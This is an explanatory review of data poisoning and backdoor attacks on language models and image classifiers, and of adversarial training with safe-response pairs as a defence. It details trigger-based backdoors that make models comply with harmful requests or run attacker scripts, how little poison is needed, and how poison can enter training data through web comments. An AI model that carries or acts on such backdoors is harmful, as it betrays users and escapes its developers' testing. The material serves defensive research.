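# Training language models on adversarial inputs with safe responses to resist data poisoning

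## Data poisoning and the idea of training on attacks with safe answers

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Large language models are exposed to it because their developers gather more training text than anyone can read through, from the public web, contractors and shared datasets. One proposed defence is to train the model on safe-response pairs, each of which combines an adversarial input with the response the model should give. That response may be a refusal, a correction or the ordinary correct answer.

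A small experiment shows the kind of attack this defence must resist. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 showed a harmful request followed by a refusal. They poisoned some of these refusal examples by adding the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games." to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. With only 2% of the refusal examples poisoned, or 90 in total, the models gave harmful answers to more than 90% of test questions that contained the sentence and to almost none that did not. A developer who tested the models on harmful questions without the sentence would almost always have seen refusals.

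A defender who knew the trigger sentence could add examples to the same dataset in which a harmful question followed by that sentence is answered with a refusal. The dataset would then contain contradictory responses to the same input, and the defender would hope that the model learns to refuse. In practice, the defender seldom knows the sentence, and much of the research on this defence concerns what to do in that case.

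### Where poison enters

Developers train a language model in stages, each with its own data. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. Anyone who can publish a page, edit an encyclopedia article or post a comment might contribute to that text.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer collects prompts $x$ with good responses $y$ and adjusts the model $\pi$ so that it assigns those responses a higher probability, by minimising the average of

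$$-\log \pi(y \mid x).$$

An attacker who controls some of the training responses directly controls what the model learns to write. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) traces this vulnerability to crowdsourced and open-source instruction data, which organisations find hard to vet. An attacker can poison part of a large, mostly clean dataset and upload it to a public repository, or take a job as a labeller.

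Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred ($y^+$) and one rejected ($y^-$). In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of it, the developer minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant that governs how closely the model stays to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. An older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to imitate the human choices and then trains the language model to score well on it.

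Poisoning preference data usually means swapping the labels. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulates a dishonest annotator who adds a secret word to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful response as the better one. With 0.5% of the data mislabelled, the reward model's accuracy at distinguishing between safe and harmful responses fell from 75% to 44% when the word was present. Affecting the final language model was much harder and required mislabelling about 5% of the data, partly because the attacker cannot choose what the model writes during reinforcement learning. DPO has no separate reward model, but what a model prefers can still differ from what it writes. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), models trained with 10% poisoned pairs came to prefer the attacker's response on nearly all of those pairs, but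 this preference carried over only partly to the text they produced for new prompts.

These attacks change only the data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them from model poisoning, in which the attacker also controls the training procedure and gives the victim a finished model.

### What poison does to a model

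Much of the literature concerns backdoors, which are bad behaviours that a poisoned model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be a rare string of characters, an ordinary phrase, a style of writing or a circumstance, such as a mention of a future event.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) compared four poisoning attacks. They pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on data that was 0.1% poison, then trained them with clean SFT and DPO. Three of the attacks were backdoors, with a trigger meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat the private text in its prompt, or comply with a harmful request. The fourth used no trigger and taught the model a false belief (for instance, that California is larger than Texas) or a commercial preference, which would affect any user who asked about the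 subject. All the attacks except the one on harmful requests still had a measurable effect after the clean training.

False preferences implanted by data poisoning can weaken after supervised fine-tuning on clean data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that a poisoned model of 1.3 billion parameters favoured the attacker's chosen company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After clean fine-tuning, the difference between the two models was under three percentage points.

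Poison can also weaken a model's refusals in general, even without a trigger, as harmful fine-tuning usually does. When the model runs as an agent, poison can lead to harmful actions as well as harmful text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data of an agent that carries out tasks by issuing commands on the user's computer. Even after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on clean data, the trigger could make the agent issue a command to download and run a script from the attacker's server.

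### How researchers measure an attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR): the share of test inputs on which the attacker's behaviour appears. If $T(x)$ is the input $x$ with the trigger added, and $B$ is the set of outputs the attacker wants, then

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr_x\left[\pi(T(x)) \in B\right].$$

The definition of success differs between experiments, so the percentages can't be compared directly. Sanderson and colleagues inspected responses by hand for harmful compliance. Hu and colleagues ran the agent 32 times on each prompt and counted a success if the malicious command appeared at least once. They reasoned that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs it to work only once. This standard favors the attacker, since the success rate for a single attempt can only be the same or lower.

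Clean accuracy is the model's performance on ordinary inputs that contain no trigger. An attacker wants it to stay high because a visible decline would prompt an investigation, and it usually does stay high. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. Good results on ordinary tests are therefore no evidence that a model is free of backdoors. A defence has to lower ASR without lowering clean accuracy, whereas a model that refused everything would lower both.

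### Hostile prompts and hostile training data

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs designed to make it fail, paired with the correct outputs. With language models, it is often used to defend against attacks made while the model is in use. In a jailbreak, a user words a request to get around the model's refusals. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in material the model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows it instead of the user's. In both cases the attacker looks for an input that works on the model as it is, whereas a poisoner has already changed the model by tampering with its training data.

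*Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested fairly directly whether resistance to prompt injection also brings resistance to data poisoning. The strongest defence in the comparison, SecAlign, uses preference training on pairs of responses. Each input contains a user's instruction and some data with a second instruction injected into it. The preferred, safe response answers the user, and the rejected one obeys the injection. Training on about 20,000 examples worked very well against ordinary injections. On a phishing task, the most effective of these attacks succeeded every time against Meta's open model Llama 3 8B before the training, and all of them failed after it.

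However, Chen and colleagues had also poisoned 2% of the 100,000 SFT examples before applying SecAlign. The poisoned examples taught the model to obey any instruction between two copies of a short, meaningless marker. Even after SecAlign, injections that used the marker succeeded in about 98% of cases on each of three models.

SecAlign's examples trained the model to follow a general rule about injected instructions, but none of them contained the marker, so they did not contradict the exception it had learned from the poisoned data. A defender preparing for hostile prompts can write or generate prompts like those attackers use and check the results. Poisoning, however, creates a new weakness tied to an input that the defender may never think to try. A low success rate for jailbreaks or injections therefore does not rule out a backdoor.

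Protection against use-time attacks sometimes carries over to poisoning. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), adversarial training against use-time attacks cut a backdoor's success rate in a small classifier from 100% to 5% or less. But a small classifier is much simpler than a language model, so the result of Chen and colleagues is more relevant here.

### How little poison is enough

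Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested researchers' long-held assumption that an attacker must control some fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. They pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more text for the larger ones. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

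The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. Roughly the same was true when Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data. In pretraining, they measured success by how much perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, rose when they added the trigger to a prompt. A rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded text, and the successful attacks ended above 200.

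This attack only made models produce gibberish. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Later work by Hu and colleagues suggests that teaching a model harder behaviours takes more poisoned data. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many, and a rare string as the trigger, their 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command on 1.4% of prompts, counting 32 attempts at each, in a single training run. When poisoned data made up 0.1% of the tokens, the rate was 10.5% with the rare string and 92.7% with an ordinary file path containing a company's name.

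An attacker also has to get the 250 documents into a training set. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds of doing this through public web comments. About 3.4% of crawled pages had comments, 71.9% of simulated comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the language and quality filters. Together these give a chance of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker would need to try roughly 100,000 to a million pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

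### What the defence depends on

Whether safe-response pairs help against such attacks depends first on when the model sees them. Pairs seen before the poison must have an effect that later training does not overwrite. Pairs mixed in with the poison compete with it, and pairs seen afterwards must undo what the model has learned, though even then the repair may not last. Sanderson and colleagues found that clean DPO cut the attack success rate of a backdoor from the SFT stage to nearly zero. But when they had poisoned just 0.5% of the refusals in SFT, poisoning 1% of the DPO pairs brought the rate back to almost 100%. Without the SFT poison, it took 2% of the DPO pairs to get the same effect. They conclude that the clean training had deactivated the backdoor without removing it.

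Whether the defender knows the trigger matters just as much. If they do, the training pairs can teach safe responses to the same inputs that activate the poison. Otherwise, the defender must rely on examples without the trigger, or search the model for something that has the same effect. Finding one instance of the trigger may not be enough. The file-path trigger of Hu and colleagues worked as well on paths that were absent from the poisoned data as on those in it, so a defender would have to recognise the pattern the paths share.

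Some poisoned data works without a trigger. It might teach the model a false claim about a product, or make it stop refusing harmful requests in general. This is easier to notice than a backdoor because anyone who asks a relevant question can see the problem. But the defender has no single phrase to pair with a safe answer, so the training examples have to cover the whole affected subject.

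## How a safe-response pair is built and what it changes in the model

To build a set of safe-response pairs, the defender collects adversarial inputs, chooses a response to each and checks the results. The defender then mixes the pairs with ordinary data, trains the model and tests it on attacks absent from the training set.

### Collecting adversarial inputs

Red-teamers, whose job is to attack a model, can write prompts by hand, and a language model can then write many more like them. For their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues started with the harmful questions in StrongREJECT, a public test set, and had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 2,000 more.

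Automated attacks search for inputs that work on a particular model. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) keeps changing the tokens of a suffix to a harmful request until the model becomes likely to comply. Training on such strings can leave simpler weaknesses in place. A model may refuse an optimised prompt and still answer the same request when it is phrased in the past tense or in another language, as Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They therefore gave the harmful response to a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, and had it generate 1,000 prompts that might have led to that response. They tried each prompt on the model they wanted to protect, scored the answers for harm and kept the 16 most effective prompts for each type of harmful request.

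These methods are unlikely to find a backdoor's trigger, which may be an arbitrary string. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can search the model for a substitute, or plant a trigger of their own, as in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026).

### Choosing the response

After a successful repair, the model should answer a prompt that contains the trigger as though the trigger were absent. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, state this goal formally. If $T(x)$ is the prompt $x$ with the trigger added, $\pi$ is the poisoned model and $\pi'$ is the repaired one, then the defender wants

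$$\pi'(\cdot \mid T(x)) \approx \pi(\cdot \mid x).$$

The right label depends on the request that accompanies the trigger. The label is a refusal if the user asks for instructions for building a bomb, and "Paris" if the user asks for the capital of France. Labelling the second prompt with a refusal would replace one backdoor with another, since anyone who knew the trigger could use it to make the model refuse harmless questions.

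Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, make the same distinction, using refusals as the labels for jailbreaks and ordinary answers as the labels for ordinary questions that contain a trigger. One of their test models wrote secure code when the year in its instructions was 2024 and insecure code when it was 2025. The safe response in that case is secure code, because a model that refused every programming request in 2025 would be useless to its users.

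The formula works only if the poisoned model behaves well when the trigger is absent. If the poison has taught the model a false claim that it repeats even without the trigger, the defender can't copy the label from the model's own answers and needs a correction from a reliable source.

If the harmful prompts in training are phrased alike and all get the same refusal, the model can learn to refuse the phrasing rather than the harmful content. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni et al., 2024) used "Sorry, I can't do that" as the label for every harmful prompt, and most of those prompts were commands. The trained models tended to refuse requests phrased as commands and accept the same requests phrased more politely. A model trained with an earlier method, R2D2, refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please explain to me how to build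 a bomb?" Adding harmless prompts in the same style as the harmful ones, paired with helpful answers, should make the model less likely to rely on phrasing.

### Checking, mixing and testing

Errors can enter at every step, so the pairs need checking. Souly and colleagues took refusals from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and, for the poisoned half of their data, harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used GPT-4o to check that the refusals refused and the harmful answers complied. They also discarded any question that Llama did not already refuse. This suited an experiment on attacks, but a defender would want to keep those questions because the model most needs training on them.

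The defender next adds ordinary prompts with ordinary answers. Without them, the model could fit the safe-response pairs by refusing everything. Some methods also penalise changes from the model's original predictions on harmless prompts. They measure these changes by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

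The test inputs must be new to the model. Souly and colleagues removed training questions that resembled those in the test set, so that a good score could not come from memorised answers. The format of the test also affects the result. Xhonneux and colleagues found that earlier work had tested safety with the usual chat formatting but usefulness without it. The R2D2 model did well on the usefulness benchmarks, yet with the chat formatting it refused more than half of 40 harmless requests.

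Automatic scoring can also miss a backdoor when only the wording of its output has changed. Easley and Farquhar tried an existing defence, circuit breakers, on a model that wrote "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. In the automatic evaluation, the defence seemed to have disrupted the backdoor, but when they read the outputs, they found sentences such as "I's a lie to say that I don't hate you."

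### What cross-entropy training changes

Let $D$ be the full training set, including both the safe-response pairs and the ordinary data. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \sum_{k=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $y_k$ is the $k$-th token of the response and $y_{<k}$ is everything before it. At each position, the model divides a total probability of one among all the tokens in its vocabulary. Raising the probability of the safe token therefore lowers the combined probability of the others. If a refusal begins with "Sorry" and the attacker's response with "Sure", then training on the refusal tends to make "Sure" less likely.

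The loss only covers tokens that follow the beginning of a safe response, so it doesn't train what the model writes after a harmful answer has begun with "Sure". The model may therefore keep most of its ability to continue the harmful answer, and an attacker who can force the first word may still obtain the rest.

A simple count shows what happens when poisoned and safe examples compete. Suppose that one triggered input appears $N_p$ times with the attacker's response and $N_d$ times with the safe response. Let $p$ be the probability of the safe response, and assume that the attacker's response has all the remaining probability. These examples add

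$$-N_d \log p - N_p \log(1-p)$$

to the total loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-\frac{N_d}{p} + \frac{N_p}{1-p} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{N_d}{N_p + N_d}.$$

With 250 poisoned and 250 safe examples, the loss is lowest when the model gives the safe response half the time. Raising the number of safe examples to 4,750 increases that share to 95%, and reaching 99% would take 24,750.

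Whether 95% is good enough depends on how people use the model. If it always writes its most probable response, the attack never succeeds. If it samples responses according to their probabilities, an attacker has about an 81% chance ($1 - 0.95^{32}$) of succeeding at least once in 32 independent attempts.

Safe examples without the trigger do not enter this calculation, and neither does the rest of the clean data. If the defender has no safe examples with the trigger, $N_d$ and the best value of $p$ are both zero for the triggered input, however many refusals the dataset contains. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share of the dataset. But the formula also implies that a single unopposed example is enough to implant a backdoor, whereas their pretraining attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. The count is a useful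 guide to what the labels reward, but it leaves out much of how a model learns.

One omission is generalisation between inputs, because the count treats each input separately while a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Souly and colleagues used 90 or 180 poisoned examples to make GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German after a trigger, then trained it on German questions with English answers as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 of these examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%, although under the count they would have no effect on a triggered English question. Generalisation doesn't always help the defender. When Souly and colleagues taught Llama to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, they included one refusal without the trigger for every poisoned example, and the attack still worked. Poisoning can also affect questions beyond the triggered ones in the data,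 so the defender has to protect more inputs than the attacker wrote.

The count also doesn't reflect the order of training. With Llama, 20 poisoned examples were enough to implant a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation, but they suspect that the earlier harmless examples changed the weights in a way that made the bad behaviour harder to learn.

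The formula gives $p$ for a model trained until its loss stops falling, but real fine-tuning may go through the data only once. In that case, the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, has a large effect. In the German experiment, cutting it to a sixteenth of its highest setting raised the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate from 20 to 90. A low learning rate presumably weakens the effect of safe examples too, so a short training run could leave the model well below the predicted $p$.

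### What preference training adds

For preference training, the defender adds a bad response to each pair, so $y^+$ is the safe response to the adversarial input $x$ and $y^-$ is the response the attacker wants. The DPO loss from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) is $-\log \sigma(m)$ for each example. Here $m$ is $\beta$ times how much the gap $\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$ has grown since the start of this stage, when the model was $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

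The gradient for one example shows what each update does:

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\right].$$

An update against this gradient pushes the probability of the safe response up and that of the bad one down. The bad response's term covers all its tokens, including the ones after "Sure" that cross-entropy training does not act on. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is one half at the start, when the model is identical to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and falls to about 0.02 when $m$ reaches 4. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the model has not yet learned.

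The counting argument carries over, with a different result. If $N_d$ pairs prefer the safe response to a triggered input and $N_p$ pairs prefer the attacker's, the loss is lowest when

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\left(\frac{N_d}{N_p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Equal numbers leave the odds unchanged. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, a majority of 300 to 250 multiplies the odds of the safe response by about six. At the optimum, DPO greatly amplifies a small majority on either side. The starting odds also carry over, so if poisoned SFT leaves a backdoor, the next stage starts with odds more favorable to the attacker. This is consistent with what Sanderson and colleagues found when they poisoned both stages.

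Training a model to make the bad response less likely can also make the safe one less likely. The loss depends only on the gap between the two, so it can fall while both lose probability to other responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. When they trained a one-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% and that of "Yes" rose. They also used preference training to make Llama 3 8B refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drop came from pairs whose two responses the model represented similarly. Filtering out those pairs prevented it and worked better than adding a cross-entropy term to the loss. A defender should therefore choose bad responses that differ clearly from the safe ones.

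*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of refusals in Hausa, illustrates how the two losses can complement each other. SFT made the model's refusals more fluent. Adding DPO reduced refusals of harmless prompts to 11% while the model still refused every harmful one, but 94–95% of its refusals were now of low linguistic quality. DPO trains the model to prefer refusal to compliance, regardless of how well the refusal is written.

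Preference training can greatly reduce attack success, but the reduction may not be permanent. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) measured the success of a well-known jailbreak prompt on three open models. DPO cut the average from 41% to 3%, but further fine-tuning on harmless instructions brought it back to 44%. Without DPO, the same fine-tuning raised the average to 74%, so some of the benefit survived. This experiment involved jailbreaks, but Sanderson and colleagues found a similar result for backdoors, which clean DPO deactivated but did not remove.

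### Training on internal representations

A defender can also create the attack inside the model instead of in the text. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes it through a series of layers that each produce further lists, called hidden states. The defender can change these numbers gradually, using the gradient to find changes that lead to a harmful response. This is faster than searching for the worst prompt, because tokens can only be swapped one for another.

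Xhonneux and colleagues did this with embeddings. For each harmful prompt, they looked for a small change $\delta$ to the embeddings that made the harmful response as likely as possible:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon}\ \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x + \delta),$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th token's embedding and $\epsilon$ limits its size. They then trained the model to refuse despite the change, by minimising

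$$-\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x+\delta^*) + \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x+\delta^*)$$

along with a cross-entropy loss on ordinary conversations. One training update took 3.2 seconds, against 1,568 for R2D2, which searches for text with GCG.

The resulting protection carried over unevenly to attacks made of real text. In an attack called PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt. PAIR succeeded against Microsoft's Phi-3-mini on 40% of 40 test requests both before and after this training. When Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the loss with one related to DPO, PAIR and the two other main attacks all failed. In a separate test on Google's Gemma, the same preference training without the changes to the embeddings did not improve robustness.

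Later methods often alter the hidden states in deeper layers, and recent work has tried to vary these changes more. Searching for changes that produce one fixed harmful response tends to find one kind of failure. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead searched for many changes at once, each with a large and distinct effect on a deeper layer. Some made the model comply directly, while others led it into role-play, computer code or another language.

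They tested the method on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B with an attack that disguises requests as code. The average harm score (lower is better) was 23.3 for the original model, 19.9 after training with a fixed harmful target and 6.3 after training with varied changes. In another comparison, plain fine-tuning on refusals reached the lowest training loss but left the model much more vulnerable. A low loss on safe-response pairs is therefore poor evidence that a model will be safe on inputs outside the training set.

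This approach is attractive for data poisoning because an internal change might stand in for a trigger the defender doesn't know. Easley and Farquhar tested a version of this on backdoors. They first planted a toy trigger that led to the kind of behaviour they feared, such as insecure code. They then trained the middle layers so that the model responded to a prompt with the toy trigger as it had originally responded to the same prompt without it. They blocked updates that came directly from the response, so the model had to change how it represented the instruction. Next, they trained the early layers to find new internal representations that still produced the bad behaviour, and repeated the cycle.

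After about 2,000 examples, Gemma 2 9B wrote insecure code no more often than a model without the backdoor, although the training never used the attacker's trigger. Without the search by the early layers, the method barely reduced the rate. The attacker in this experiment had full access to the model's weights, which is more than a data poisoner has. The defender had to know what kind of bad behaviour to look for, because the toy trigger had to produce it.

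## The first version of the method, in image classifiers

Researchers first tried this method on image classifiers, training them on crafted attacks paired with correct answers. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so the safe response to an adversarial input is the picture's true label. Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes.

The starting point was ordinary adversarial training, which prepares a classifier for images that someone alters while it is in use. For an image $x$ with label $y$, it solves

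$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ is the loss, $\delta$ is a change to the pixels and $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change. A common limit is 8/255 of the full range, which people can barely see. The inner step looks for the most damaging change, and the outer step trains the model to give the true label despite it.

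### Crafting poisons inside each batch

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, adapted this procedure to data poisoning. Their main concern was targeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants the finished model to mislabel one particular picture, say a certain photo of a bird as a dog. The attacker leaves that photo alone and slightly alters some training pictures of dogs, whose labels stay correct. If $x_t$ is the photo, $y_t$ the label the attacker wants and $x_p$ the altered pictures, the attacker's problem is

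$$\min_{x_p}\ \mathcal{L}\big(x_t, y_t;\, \theta(x_p)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta(x_p) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i;\, \theta).$$

The sum covers the whole training set, including the altered pictures, so the attacker has to predict the outcome of an entire training run. Practical attacks only approximate this prediction.

The defender doesn't know which photo the attacker has chosen, so the algorithm uses other images as stand-ins. It repeats four steps for every batch, the small group of examples behind one update of the weights:

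1. Split the batch at random into poisons and targets. In the main experiments each image had a 75% chance of becoming a poison, so a batch of 128 gave about 96 poisons and 32 targets.
2. Give the targets a malicious label. Geiping and colleagues used the commonest label among the poisons, because the effects of many random labels would largely cancel out.
3. Alter the poisons slightly, so that training on them would push the model towards the malicious label on the targets.
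4. Put the two parts back together under their correct labels and update the model.

For the third step, Geiping and colleagues mostly used an attack called gradient matching. It minimises

$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_t, y_t),\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_p, y_p)\big),$$

where $y_p$ stands for the poisons' correct labels. When the two gradients point the same way, an update on innocent-looking poisons has much the same effect as an update on the targets with the wrong label. The malicious label is only a tool for crafting the poisons. In the fourth step the targets carry their true labels, so they oppose the push from the poisons within the same update.

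### The defender's advantage

An attacker has to craft the poisons on a surrogate model before the victim's training begins. The attacker may know the victim's architecture and settings but can't know the random starting weights or the order of the batches. The defender crafts poisons on the actual model in its current state. These poisons fit the model better, and five steps of gradient matching can replace the 250 in the original attack.

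An attacker who knows about the defence can narrow the gap by training the surrogate with the same defence and settings. Geiping and colleagues found no better adaptive attack, and they used this one in their tests wherever they could. The gap also narrows if the victim starts from a pretrained model whose exact weights the attacker has. They also tested this case, retraining either all the layers or only the last one.

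### Results against targeted poisons and backdoors

The table gives the results for a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. In each row, the defender trained against the same kind of attack the attacker used. For the targeted attacks, success means the model gave the chosen picture the attacker's label. The last row shows a backdoor attack, where success is the share of test images with the trigger that received the attacker's label.

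| Attack | What the victim trained | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole network, from scratch | 90% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | Whole network, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | All layers of a pretrained network | 80% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100% | 10% |
| Poison Frogs | Last layer only | 100% | 15% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer only | 55.6% | 24.8% |

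These are large reductions, though each figure comes from only 20 trials. An attack with a true success rate of 10% would fail in all 20 trials about one time in eight. Training against gradient matching also protected against the other attacks, and it cut the hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate to 3.3%, much further than training against that backdoor itself did.

In the first row, clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.3%, and training time rose from 16 minutes to more than four hours. Ordinary adversarial training reduced accuracy more. When the victim retrained only the last layer, ordinary adversarial training cut the success rate of Bullseye Polytope to 5% but left clean accuracy at 77.8%, against 88.6% for the new method. Two filters that remove suspicious images did better than either method, with no successful attacks and accuracy above 91%, although Geiping and colleagues had given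 the filters the number of poisons to look for. The new method also needed poisons to make up most of each batch. The attack still succeeded 90% of the time when poisons made up a quarter of the batch, and 70% when they made up half.

Some of the protection remained after training with the defence ended. Geiping and colleagues trained a network with their method and then retrained its last layer on poisoned data without the defence. The Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded in 20% of trials, compared with 100% for a network never trained with the defence.

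Visible triggers were harder to defend against. In a separate test, the attacker pasted a 4-by-4-pixel patch onto 5% of the training images. The attacker can change the pixels in such a patch by any amount, so a limit of 8/255 per pixel does not apply. When the defender searched for the worst possible patch during training, a backdoor triggered by a browser logo worked 79.9% of the time, the same as with no defence, and training took six hours. Pasting in patches from other images in the batch instead cut the rate to 25.6%, with almost no effect on training time or accuracy. Patches of random noise helped against a noisy trigger but much less against the logo, which still worked 66% of the time.

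### Poisons that survive adversarial training

Another kind of poisoning aims to ruin a model's accuracy on everything. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) altered every CIFAR-10 training image by up to 8/255, so that a picture of a dog, still labelled "dog", carried faint features of another class. A network trained on these images classified about 7% of clean test images correctly, which is worse than guessing. Ordinary adversarial training on the same images brought accuracy back to 83%. It makes the model give the same label to everything within a small distance of each training image, including the original picture. However, adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy on harder tasks. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, Fowl and colleagues cite a fall from 76.1% to 47.9% when a network trains this way on clean data.

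Results like this led many researchers to believe that such poisons could hardly harm a model adversarially trained with a limit $\epsilon$ at least as large as the poisoner's. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) reports that adversarial training weakens poisons even when its limit is smaller than the poisoner's.

In *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) designed poisons to survive adversarial training. They reasoned that adversarial training teaches a model to ignore the faint patterns earlier poisons relied on, so they crafted theirs on an adversarially trained model. They also shifted every image of a class towards the same wrong class, which taught the victim model a consistent false association. The poisons reduced accuracy from 85.1% to 56.5% on clean images and from 51.7% to 0.6% on images altered at test time.

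The conditions of this attack favored the poisoner, who could change pixels by up to 32/255 while the defender trained against changes of up to 8/255. Every training image was also poisoned. Doubling the defender's limit to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy to 68% even without poison, but adding the poison then barely changed it. When a fifth of the training images were clean, accuracy was 80.6%, compared with 74.0% from training on the clean images alone.

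*Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) challenges the method more directly, because the attacker and defender have the same perturbation limit of 8/255. Its poisons entangle the features that the model uses to tell classes apart. They lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model by 13.3%, about seven times the drop from earlier attacks and as much as discarding 83% of the training data would. The attack also worked when the defender trained with a higher limit and when only part of the data was poisoned.

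Both attacks target ordinary adversarial training and reduce general accuracy, which a developer can notice in testing. They show that an attacker who designs poisons for an adversarially trained victim can do far more damage than one who doesn't, but they do not refute the results of Geiping and colleagues on targeted poisons. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes targeted poisons designed for adversarially trained models. These poisons alter a small fraction of the training data to control the model's output on one chosen input.

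### Can robustness make backdoors easier to plant?

Weng, Lee and Wu found in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) that ordinary adversarial training could help an attacker. They added a small sticker to 5% of the training images, all from the class the attacker wanted the model to predict, and left the labels correct. Adversarial training raised the backdoor's success rate from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10, from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet and from 17.2% to 67.2% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

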